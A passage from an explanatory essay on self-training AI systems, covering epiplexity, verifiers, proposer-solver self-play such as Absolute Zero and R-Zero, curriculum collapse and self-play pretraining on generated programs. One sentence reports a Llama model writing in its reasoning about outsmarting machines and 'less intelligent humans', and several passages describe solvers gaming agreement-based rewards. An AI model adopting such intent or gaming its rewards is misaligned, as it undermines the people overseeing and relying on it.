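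With rule 15, every step shifts the pattern one place to the right and swaps the 0s and 1s, so after 48 steps the swaps cancel and only the shift remains. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, the loss never improved, so the output was as unpredictable as coin tosses and had no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

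Finzi and colleagues attribute the last result to patterns that appear when rule 54 runs. Some, known as gliders, travel along the row and change in regular ways when they collide. A model that can't simulate all 48 steps can still predict much of the outcome by learning how gliders move. The one-line rule doesn't describe gliders, so the model had to extract that information from the computation.

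More computing power can make this knowledge unnecessary. In a 64-step version of the experiment, some models had to write out the row after every four steps before giving the final one. With little training, they did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Beyond a certain amount of compute, they did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule itself.

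The same explanation applies to AlphaZero's network. A player needs the knowledge it holds because minimax is too slow, just as the models needed to learn about gliders because they couldn't run the rule. An AI system that writes and runs its own programs doesn't need to learn about gliders if it has the code for rule 54, because it can call the function 48 times. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about market simulators. A model that sees only simulated prices has to discover the structure behind them, but if it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply.

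### Learning a method that the generator never used

The learner may also need a method that was not used to generate the data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, then hid the first h bits of each starting row, with h between 0 and 5. The model had to predict the final row from the remaining bits.

With three bits hidden, 2³ = 8 starting rows are possible, so even a perfect model needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to specify which of the eight outcomes occurred. The trained models reached the corresponding limit for each number of hidden bits, h, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with the models working out the result of every possible starting row and eliminating candidates as they read the output. The data generator only runs the rule forwards once and deletes a few bits. Epiplexity also grew with h.

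The same difference occurs when a program makes repair exercises by deleting a line from working code, since restoring the line may take a lot of understanding and deleting it takes none. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the process used to produce synthetic data shouldn't be easy to reverse. Rewriting a date from one format into another is easy to reverse, so there is little to learn from even a million such exercises.

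### Structure that doesn't help

Epiplexity counts all learnable structure, whether or not it is useful. Finzi and colleagues state that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. For example, a model could learn a lot about rule 54 without getting better at repairing software.

There is some evidence that structure transfers. In one experiment, researchers trained models on the same chess games written in two orders. One order gave the moves first and then the final board, which a simple calculation could produce from the moves. The other gave the board first, so the model had to infer the moves. The board-first order produced higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but only equally good at solving chess puzzles.

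In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the original researchers, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested". They trained small models on five kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and computer code, and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average performance on seven other tasks. With only five data points, the result is borderline significant (p = 0.05). Choosing training data by predicted epiplexity raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average score to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% without selection. These gains are small but in the predicted direction.

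*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) presents a case in which more learned structure goes with worse results. Dataset A had elaborate background patterns, but only 10% of its sequences contained the cue for a later task. Dataset B had simpler patterns, and 95% of its sequences contained the cue. Dataset A scored higher on Li's measure of learned structure in all three runs, yet models trained on B did better on the later task in two of them.

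Li's counterexample supports Finzi and colleagues' caveat more than it undermines epiplexity. Li's measure is essentially the lowest loss the model reached, and Finzi and colleagues stress that loss reflects the remaining unpredictability, not the structure the model has learned. Li also tested only one artificial task. Still, given the counterexample, we can't safely assume that a dataset with a lot of structure will be useful.

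### What a verifier adds by choosing

A verifier can be a second source of information, because accepting some samples and rejecting others says something about its standard. If it accepts one sample in 1,024, an acceptance conveys up to

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

If a verifier accepts one attempt in 1,024, an acceptance conveys 10 bits, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. A rejection conveys only log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits, because it was very likely. A million acceptances would take about a billion attempts and convey at most 1.4 megabytes, including the information from rejections. A verifier that returns a score or an error message can convey more per attempt.

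These figures are upper limits, because the verdict adds no information if the model could already predict which sample would pass. The information also covers only what the verifier checks, so the three leap-year tests provide no information about whether 1900 was a leap year, however many programs the system runs through them.

A verifier that relies only on the model's own judgments adds no outside information. Let W be a fact about the world and X the model's weights. The model both generates and judges the samples, so the verdict Y depends only on X and on random numbers independent of W. By the data processing inequality, Y can't contain more information about W than X does.

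Such a verifier can still change how the model behaves. Suppose that a model, when asked which month a shop opened, answers March 60% of the time and May 40% of the time. March will win a majority vote among 101 independent answers about 98% of the time, so training on the winners will make the model answer March almost always. This makes the model more reliable if the shop did open in March, but more consistently wrong if it opened in May, and further voting will not reveal the mistake.

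What the system can gain from a verdict depends on what the verifier consults:

| Verifier | What determines the verdict | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The model's weights | Which answers the model favours |
| A Python interpreter | The program and the rules of Python | What the program does |
| Tests that a person wrote | The program and that person's expectations | Part of what the person wants |
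| A timer on a real chip | The program and the hardware | How the chip behaves |

The interpreter carries out calculations that the model might get wrong or be unable to finish by reasoning alone, but it provides no facts about the world. The last two verifiers supply information that reasoning could not replace. For example, when NVIDIA's agent spent a week speeding up code for Blackwell chips, each timing was a measurement of a physical chip.

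Su and colleagues note that earlier systems used code execution and similar checks to keep a generator from drifting towards material that the learner could memorise without learning anything general. Their own generator has no external verifier and is rewarded for the learner's gain in epiplexity. Its output may expose useful structure, but it can't supply a fact about the world that is absent from both the generator's and the learner's weights.

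### Consequences and contingent facts

The information-theoretic objection therefore doesn't show that self-training can't add ability. Both theorems remain true, but a learner with limited computing power can gain a lot when further computation supplies consequences it couldn't have worked out in time, such as a good move in a chess position, a proof of a theorem or a shorter program for a known task. The third premise could therefore be true in principle, but this doesn't show that any particular training loop finds useful consequences or that the model retains them.

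Computation can't supply facts that could have been otherwise and that don't follow from what the system already has. A program could in principle compute the best reply to a chess opening from the rules alone, but it would need outside data to report who won last week's tournament.

Simulations can produce new data, but they depend on earlier observations. Finzi and colleagues point out that synthetic data could in principle replace all natural data if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind it. That simulation would need the correct laws of physics and an accurate starting state, both of which have to come from observation, and it would probably need more computing power than any physical machine could provide. For a narrower question, such as how a known steel behaves under load, engineers may already have measured enough for a simulation to give a reliable answer.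 If a new steel's properties don't follow from existing measurements, someone has to make a sample and test it.

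## Systems that set their own problems, and why they stall

A computer can work out endless consequences of the rules of Python, but not all of them make useful training tasks. The fourth premise is that a system can keep finding tasks just beyond what it can reliably do, without people writing them.

In board games such as Go, a program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. Programming has no opponent, so researchers split the work between a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which attempts them. The proposer earns a reward for problems that are hard but not impossible for the solver. In principle, the problems then get harder as the solver improves.

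### One program, three puzzles

The best-known system of this kind comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. One language model plays both roles, and a Python interpreter checks the work. Training repeats five steps:

1. Propose. The system shows the model a few of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one. The model writes a program and an input for it.
2. Run. The interpreter runs the program on the input and records the output. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
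3. Hide. The system conceals the program, the input or the output.
4. Solve. The model tries to recover the missing part several times.
5. Update. Both roles receive rewards, and the training procedure changes the model's weights.

Suppose the model proposes this program and input:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)

f([3, 4, 7, 10])      # the interpreter returns 14
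```

The solver must trace the code to get 14 if the output is missing, or find a list that produces 14 if the input is missing. The answer [14] is accepted even though it differs from the original list, because the interpreter checks only the result.

A problem in which the solver must find the program takes more preparation, because many different programs can turn the same list into the number 14. The proposer writes more inputs and a short description, and the interpreter runs the program on those inputs to get the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs. Its program must also get the other half right, so a program that only stores the visible answers fails.

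The answers can't contain the kind of mistake people make when writing tests, because the correct answer to each task is whatever the program does, whether or not anyone would want a program that does it. Hindsight relabelling produces correct training examples in the same way.

The proposer's reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that tasks with no successes or no failures earn nothing. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, the proposer earns 0.75, and with 6 it earns 0.25. The highest reward for 8 attempts, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as a preference for moderate difficulty. Such a task might require a clever idea or just tedious arithmetic.

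### Scores against human-written tasks

The team supplied one example task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and says the model could have started without it. After training, they tested the models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. Each score in the table below is the mean of the coding and mathematics scores. The last column shows the score of the best rival that started from the same model and trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected.

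| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | Best rival with human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coding model averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics, compared with 48.6 for the best rival of its size. But that rival started from the ordinary Qwen model, and human-written tasks worked better than self-set ones for both that model and Llama. Most rivals had also trained on only one of the two subjects, which lowers their average. In mathematics alone, the best rival scored 45.8, compared with 39.1 for the Absolute Zero model. Self-set tasks were competitive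 with human-written ones but not consistently better.

The larger coding models gained more. On the types of task used in training, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger models kept improving.

The Qwen models practised only on code but improved mostly in mathematics. Some of this improvement may reflect ability they already had, as in the experiments with random rewards. Llama gained little in those experiments and little here. The tests allowed one answer per problem, so they can't show whether the training did more than sharpen existing ability.

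The gain also depended little on training the proposer. When the team trained only the solver, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model still scored 45.4, against 46.8 for the full method. In these runs, at least, including earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt mattered more than training it, since removing those tasks lowered the score to 43.8.

The "zero" in the name refers to this stage of training. Qwen and Llama had already been trained on enormous amounts of human text and code, so Absolute Zero learns beyond human-supplied data only in the weakest sense. Systems that start from random weights face a much harder test. Training without human tasks also didn't remove the need for supervision. The Llama version once wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues cite such passages as a reason for continued oversight.

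### Agreement, planted bugs and proofs

R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) extends the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language. An interpreter can't check these, so R-Zero measures how often the solver's answers to the same problem agree. The proposer earns the maximum reward when half of the answers match the most common one, for example when five of ten answers are 12 and the other five are all different. R-Zero then trains the solver to answer 12, whether or not 12 is correct.

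Disagreement can mean either that a problem is hard or that it makes no sense. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of R-Zero in which the solver has to match the proposer's own answer. The share of those answers that were right fell from 56–81% in the first round, depending on the set-up, to about 32–39% in the fifth and last.

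Solvers can still improve with this method. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) lists results for R-Zero and Absolute Zero from the same 4-billion-parameter starting model, and R-Zero scored higher on six of seven mathematics benchmarks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mishra reran R-Zero but copied the Absolute Zero scores from earlier work, and R-Zero was trained directly on mathematics.

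Self-play SWE-RL, which Meta researchers released in December 2025, applies the idea to software projects. An agent plants bugs in working code and learns to repair them, getting feedback by running the code again. Like deleted lines, planted bugs are easier to make than to repair, and the original code shows that a solution exists. But the agent still needs existing code that works, and planted bugs may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

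A proof checker gives the strictest feedback. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that software can check. The system started with 3,323 formal problems, mostly derived from human mathematics collections, and tried to solve as many as possible. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. The solver made eight attempts at every problem, old and new, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

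Self-Guided Self-Play adds a third copy of the model, called the guide. The guide scores each new problem on how relevant it is to the unsolved one and how cleanly it is stated. The system multiplies this score by a difficulty reward, so the proposer gets little reward for a hard but irrelevant problem.

| System | What the proposer writes | What decides whether an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
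| Absolute Zero | A program and an input | The Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | A mathematics problem in words | The solver's most common answer |
| Self-play SWE-RL | A bug in working code | Running the code |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | A formal statement related to an unsolved one | The Lean proof checker |

### Three conditions for a closed system

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Tom Schaul, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives three conditions under which a closed system, one that receives no new data from outside, can keep learning. The system needs feedback that rewards what its designers want, coverage of a wide enough range of experience, and scale, meaning enough capacity and computing power.

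The four systems differ mainly in feedback. R-Zero's is weak because it treats the most common answer as correct, even when that answer is wrong. Lean's is strong, but it only checks whether a proof is correct, so a system can get perfect feedback and still miss the theorems worth proving. The early plateau of the smallest Absolute Zero model suggests that scale matters too. But most of the stalls that researchers have examined closely began with bad answers or repetitive problems, and more computing power would only have produced more of both.

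### Many versions of the same question

The proposer's problems can become repetitive very early. Dineen and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for five rounds and measured the variety of the proposer's problems after each. Nearly all of the loss in variety happened between the first and second rounds. The solver's average score on new problems jumped from 50% to 86% for the smaller model and from 71% to 92% for the larger. Problems with scores above 70% were too easy to use, and by the last round only 6.4% of the larger model's problems were within the useful range.

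Measures of repeated wording stayed flat, so they gave no warning. R-Zero penalises problems in the same batch that share too much text, but a proposer can avoid that penalty by rephrasing a problem or changing its numbers.

Mishra calls this narrowing "curriculum collapse". To measure it, Mishra sorted about 12,500 competition problems into 128 topic groups, using a language model's numerical representation of their meaning. Questions from the untrained model fell into 89 of the groups. After R-Zero training, the model's questions fell into only 65, and one group contained 951 questions, nearly fifty times the average.

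Almost every problem in that group was to find the smallest n for which the polynomial xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by another polynomial, such as x² + x + 1 or x⁴ + 1. A solver that has learned the method from the first few gains little from the other nine hundred.

Both teams tried to force the proposer to vary its questions. Dineen and colleagues tested vocabulary dropout, which randomly blocks a share of the proposer's tokens before each batch, except those needed for formatting. The blocked set keeps changing, so the proposer can't settle on one sentence pattern. Mishra's method, Prism, gives a bonus for questions in groups that the proposer has rarely visited, and keeps a record of those visits across rounds. It also restarts the proposer from the latest solver in each round.

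| Remedy | Model size | Test | R-Zero training | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 25% of tokens | 8 billion | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| Block 25% of tokens | 4 billion | Same | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Block 15% of tokens | 4 billion | Same | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Prism | 4 billion | MATH-500 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Prism | 4 billion | AMC, a school competition | 57.3 | 61.3 |

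Ordinary R-Zero training had barely improved the 8-billion-parameter model, which already scored 38.9 untrained. Nearly all of the gain came from blocking tokens, which also raised the problems' epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure from the previous section, by about 35%.

To test whether the dropout run produced better problems, Dineen's team had GPT-5-mini check the final sets from both runs and kept only the problems whose answers it confirmed. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on problems from the dropout run scored 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on problems from the ordinary run. This is the most direct evidence that variety helped, although it depended on an outside model to remove the wrong answers.

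The remedies need careful tuning. Blocking a quarter of the tokens helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, and it also hurt when an 8-billion-parameter proposer set problems for a 4-billion-parameter solver. Mishra tried four strengths for the topic bonus, and two gave lower MATH-500 scores than R-Zero. The bonus also reintroduces human data, because human-written problems define the topics. Prism can't reward a proposer for inventing a kind of problem that the map doesn't contain.

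### Which tasks get into training

Variety doesn't help if the tasks have no reliable answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the filter that admits tasks to the training set from the reward that the model earns on admitted tasks. Earlier work on self-play had often treated the two together.

In one study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to predict the output of Python programs it proposed itself. A filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice. The solver earned a reward for either matching the interpreter's output or agreeing with its other answers to the same question. The proposer earned a reward for difficult tasks, with difficulty measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

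The table gives accuracy on separate test programs after training. The untrained model scored about 14%.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 0.2% |
| Proposer's claim | Interpreter | – | 0.6% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |

The choice of reward made little difference with the filter, but every version without it ended far below its starting point, even when both rewards used the interpreter.

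Two failures explain why these systems stall. A solver rewarded when its answers agree can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer sixteen times. Within about 200 steps of unfiltered training, the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. A solver rewarded for matching the interpreter's output can't earn reward this way, but it may be given impossible tasks. For example, a Python program that lists the words in a set may return them in a different order each time it runs. If the training data fills with such programs, the reward no longer distinguishes good reasoning from luck.

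Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations, in which every accepted program returns exactly one whole number. The untrained model scored about 53%, and training with the filter raised that to 60–63%. Without the filter, solvers rewarded by the interpreter stayed near their starting level, at 50% and 58%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. The paper's claim that filtering matters more than reward design therefore holds for Python, where ambiguous programs are easy to write. But in the tiny language, which doesn't allow such programs, whether training collapsed depended on the solver's reward.

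The paper also reports a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its answers, a proposer that used the interpreter to measure difficulty made the Python run collapse in fewer steps than one that relied on its own claims. This is a paradox because using the interpreter ought to make the proposer more reliable. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converged more quickly. With the filter on, training with the same pair of rewards reached 67%.

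The paradox is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison of two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the tiny language, the version with the supposedly harmful proposer finished with a higher score, 38% against 18%. This result doesn't contradict a claim about speed, but it gives a designer little reason to prefer a proposer that ignores the interpreter.

The filter had to be strict. The team rewarded the solver for agreement and let through a random share of the programs that the filter should have rejected. With 5% let through, test accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks widened from 16 to 44 points. Test accuracy was still 65% at a 20% share, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. Even then, a broader average over several tests stayed slightly above its starting level, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

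Mistakes do less damage when a system trains on a fixed set of tasks, as in the experiments by Zhou's team, than in self-play, where a bad task also changes what the proposer writes next.

The strict filter prevented collapse but didn't keep the system learning. With both rewards based on the interpreter, the filtered run learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped learning. In the strictly filtered run with agreement-based rewards, fewer than 1% of late proposals qualified for training. Admitting some faulty programs didn't help, even after 150 steps without them. Pu and colleagues conclude that the proposer had run out of suitable problems and suggest occasionally giving it outside tasks.

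### Problems aimed at a target

A proposer with no target can keep producing problems that are hard but useless. Bailey and colleagues tested this by removing the unsolved problems from the proposer's prompt and the guide from its reward. The proposer still produced many statements of suitable difficulty, and Lean still checked every proof, but the solver did no better on the original problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

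Removing only the guide led to a slower decline. The proposer raised the difficulty by joining many claims with "or", as in "prove that A holds, or B holds, or C holds". Eventually more than 80% of its problems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original ones, and the conclusions it wrote grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more problems to learn from than in the full system, but it solved fewer of the original ones.

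Keeping the proposer fixed prevents this drift. The test-time version of AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model to write its problems. In Bailey's experiment, a fixed proposer beat ordinary reinforcement learning but fell behind both trained proposers, because the solver soon mastered the problems it could write.

The solver can also cause a stall. When it was trained with CISPO, a common method, its answers became so uniform that it solved nearly every problem either always or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had no signal to learn from. Another method reinforced only correct proofs, and only for problems the solver solved at most half the time. This kept the answers varied and avoided the stall.

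The full system was the most successful. After 8 million attempts, Self-Guided Self-Play had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million. Its 7-billion-parameter solver also solved more of the whole set than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. However, the larger model made four attempts per problem, while the smaller one made eight in each of about 200 rounds, roughly 1,600 in total, and trained on its successes along the way. The result shows what long practice on known problems can achieve, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at mathematics.

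The guide's contribution appears small. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the guide and 65.5% without it. Changing the data used for the fit moved the predicted limit by about one percentage point. The researchers also shaped the guide by reading its early output, noting flaws in the problems it approved and rewriting its instructions.

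Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, went further and aimed a whole training run at a single programming problem. One of their targets gives a list of numbers and asks, for each number, how large a common divisor it can share with a group of K numbers from the list. The proposer wrote smaller exercises that lead up to it:

- Find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list.
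- For every possible divisor, count how many numbers it divides.
- For each number, find its largest divisor that divides at least K numbers in the list.

The proposer also writes a reference program for each exercise, and running that program produces the correct outputs. The solver trains only on these exercises and gets no feedback on whether its answer to the target is right.

Self-play raised the average share of correct answers by 35 percentage points on problems that Qwen3-8B could solve sometimes but not reliably, and it did so without any verifier for the target. A majority vote did slightly better when the correct solution was already the model's most common one, but self-play did better when the correct solution was second or third most common. Self-play had therefore done more than reinforce the model's most common answer.

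Most of the improvement came in the first ten training steps, and problems that the untrained model solved in at most 10% of its attempts showed almost no improvement. Yoshiyama and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to make a model more consistent. They leave as an open question the problems that the model can't yet solve, which matter most for learning beyond human-supplied data.

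### How long the improvement lasts

In subjects without a clear right answer, the judge may limit progress before the tasks do. A solver can learn from a fixed judge only the distinctions the judge already makes. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver.

A judge trained on its own scores would repeat its mistakes, so J-Zero trains it on pairs of answers that should differ in quality because of how the system produced them. The judge learns to prefer the solver's answer to one from the proposer, which has had no practice at answering. It also learns to prefer an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one the solver wrote in a single attempt. These rankings are reasonable guesses, but any particular pair could be ranked wrongly.

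Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero outperformed rival methods by an average of 4.2 points in subjects with checkable answers and 8.0 points in those without. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the rivals got worse after two. Its judge began as a scoring model that another team had trained, so J-Zero also relied on outside knowledge.

Rounds vary in size between systems, so ten in one may involve more training than a hundred in another. Measured in rounds, the longest run with continued progress is by Bailey and colleagues. It lasted about 200 rounds and generated more than 6 billion tokens. Its performance was flattening towards the predicted limit of 67.1%, and the team expects harder problems to require a guide that learns during training. Every problem the system set itself was a step towards a target on a fixed list, and it could not add targets.

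## Learning from generated programs alone, with no human examples

Every self-play system in the previous section started from a model already trained on a large amount of human writing. Absolute Zero improved at mathematics after practising on code, but that earlier training could have taught it how the two subjects are connected. The fifth premise says that what a model learns from programs carries over to other subjects. A cleaner test is to train a model from random weights on only the output of generated programs, then measure how well it predicts English text, photographs or melodies.

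### Weighting every program by its length

There is a theoretical reason to expect some success. A universal Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Suppose someone feeds it random bits as its program. The chance of producing one particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10), and a particular 20-bit program is about a thousand times less likely. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this into a rule for prediction. The Solomonoff prior gives a sequence x the weight

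M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits.

Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4 and only two programs print it. A 10-bit program doubles the number each time, so it prints 8 next. A 12-bit program adds 1, then 2, then 3, so it prints 7 next. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so the rule gives 8 a probability of 80% and 7 a probability of 20%. If the next number is 7, the doubling program drops out of the sum.

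This predictor learns quickly from any source that a short program can describe, without advance examples from the source or knowledge of the subject. Suppose an N-bit program prints a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always chooses the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's share of 2^(−N) is never eliminated, so the predictor makes at most N mistakes, however long the sequence is.

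No computer can carry out the calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) made the calculation finite by capping the programs' length, running time and output, then trained neural networks to approximate it.

### Networks trained on random programs

The team generated random programs in a very small programming language, ran them, and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The networks had no access to the programs. Random sampling produces short programs more often, so a network that minimises its average error has to give more weight to simple explanations, much as Solomonoff's rule does.

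Larger networks predicted the output better. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The networks only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how much of the theoretical guarantee still holds for an imperfect network. Grau-Moya and colleagues also point out a practical drawback. People write text and code about things they care about, but a random program is very unlikely to print anything that resembles a human task.

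Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested whether such training helps with real data. His random programs were small neural networks with random weights. Each network turned a sequence of characters, at first either noise or a single repeated character, into a new sequence with some pattern. Later networks processed some of these sequences again, which added more structure. He trained a transformer on about 20 million of the resulting sequences.

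Without further training, the transformer predicted passages from Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of code much better than chance. It also beat a Markov model, a simple method that counts which characters followed the same few characters earlier in the passage. Larger transformers did better. But the transformer lost to the Markov model on most of Bloem's artificial tests, and it never solved a test in which six random bits appear and then repeat in reverse order.

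Bloem argues that general training of this kind is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible task, so training that helps with some tasks must hurt with others. But in Bloem's view, real data aren't a random draw from every possible task. If a computation produced the data, perhaps with some randomness, then patterns common to the output of computations are worth learning. This assumption covers nearly anything a computer could predict.

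### A generator and a learner

Both earlier systems drew their programs from a fixed distribution. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, added a second network that learns which programs to write. The generator writes programs and the learner predicts their output. Both are transformers of the same size, and both start from random weights. Each round has three steps:

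1. Write. The generator writes new programs. The system adds some older programs, along with copies of successful ones in which it has changed, added or removed a single symbol.
2. Run. The machine runs each program and records its output as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
3. Train. The learner practises predicting each byte from the ones before it. The generator receives a reward for each program, and training makes highly rewarded programs more likely.

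The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations of them. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores stray brackets and stops any program that takes too long. A verifier is also unnecessary, because the next byte of the output is the correct answer by definition.

Two of the programs that the generator found look like this, after the removal of one stray bracket from the second:

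```
+[.++]          prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, ...
,[.C>.C>]       prints x, x, 2x, 3x, 5x, ...
```

The machine's memory is a row of cells that start at zero. In the first program, `+` adds 1 to the current cell and `.` prints it. The brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell holds zero. Values wrap around to zero at 256, but adding 2 to an odd number always gives an odd number, so the cell never reaches zero and the program prints odd numbers until it hits a limit.

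The second program reads a random byte x with `,`. The shortcut `C` empties the current cell and adds its value to each of the next two cells, and `>` moves one cell to the right. Every cell therefore ends up with the sum of the two before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence. If x is 1, the program prints 1, 1, 2, 3, 5.

The generator had written a Fibonacci program by round 512, and possibly earlier, since Cowsik and colleagues saved its programs only once every 256 rounds. They also drew 164 million programs at random from the same language, and none printed a Fibonacci sequence. At 1,024 programs a round, random sampling would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one. It needs only about 105 rounds to find a sequence that rises by a constant amount, such as the odd numbers.

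### Why the generator isn't rewarded for difficulty

Self-play systems usually reward a proposer for problems that the solver finds hard. Cowsik's team considered this approach first but saw that it would fail, because a program that prints random bytes is as hard to predict as possible, yet the learner gains nothing from practising on it.

Their reward instead compares two directions. One is the direction in which training on a program's output would push the learner's weights. The other is the direction in which the weights have moved during the second half of training so far, which at round 1,000 means since round 500. The reward is

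| Σ push × movement |

where the sum runs over all the learner's weights and the vertical bars drop any minus sign. The push also takes account of the step size that the training procedure is currently using for each weight.

Here is an invented example with only two weights, which have moved by 3 and −2:

| Program's output | Push on the two weights | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence the learner has mastered | 0 and 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
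| Random bytes | 2 and 3 | 6 − 6 | 0 |
| A new sequence with familiar structure | 2 and −1 | 6 + 2 | 8 |

A sequence the learner has mastered doesn't push its weights in any direction, while random bytes push them strongly, but in a direction that has little to do with what the learner has been learning. With only two weights, a random direction would be exactly perpendicular to the direction of recent learning only by luck. A real learner has millions of weights, so a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to any given one. The generator gets the most reward for programs that the learner can still learn from and that build on what it has recently learned.

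Training also penalizes the generator for moving too far from its starting point, where it gave all 19 symbols (the 18 instructions and an end marker) roughly equal probability. With those starting probabilities, each extra symbol makes a particular program about 19 times less likely, so the penalty keeps some of the Solomonoff prior's bias toward short programs.

Cowsik and colleagues compared versions of the reward by training learners with one million parameters and testing them on web text. They measured loss in bits per byte, where guessing uniformly among the 256 possible byte values gives a loss of 8.

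| Generator's reward | Loss on web text |
|---|---|
| The reward described above | 5.34 |
| The same, keeping the minus sign | 5.06 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 |
| Comparison with the previous round only | 6.39 |
| Measured fall in the learner's loss | 7.40 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 |
| The reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 |

Shuffling breaks the link between a program and its reward, yet the shuffled version still achieved about three quarters of the improvement over random programs. The paper cites the shuffled row as proof that the reward matters, and the full reward did beat the shuffled one on every kind of natural data tested. But much of the benefit on text must come from something else. With shuffled rewards, the system still reuses old programs, makes one-symbol changes and trains the generator on its own programs, and the experiment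 doesn't separate the effects of these steps.

### Predicting text, images and sound

The main experiment trained models of several sizes, all under 25 million parameters, on up to 34 billion bytes of program output. The researchers then measured how well each learner predicted natural data without further training. As computing power C increased, the loss followed a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

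The loss approaches E but never reaches it, and the exponent α determines how quickly the gap between them shrinks as computing power increases. For text, α is 0.123, so ten times the computing power removes about a quarter of the gap.

The next table compares these exponents with published ones for models trained directly on the same kind of data. It also lists the losses of the one-million-parameter learners, though larger self-play models did better.

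| Data | Loss, self-play | Loss, random programs | Exponent, self-play | Exponent, trained on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
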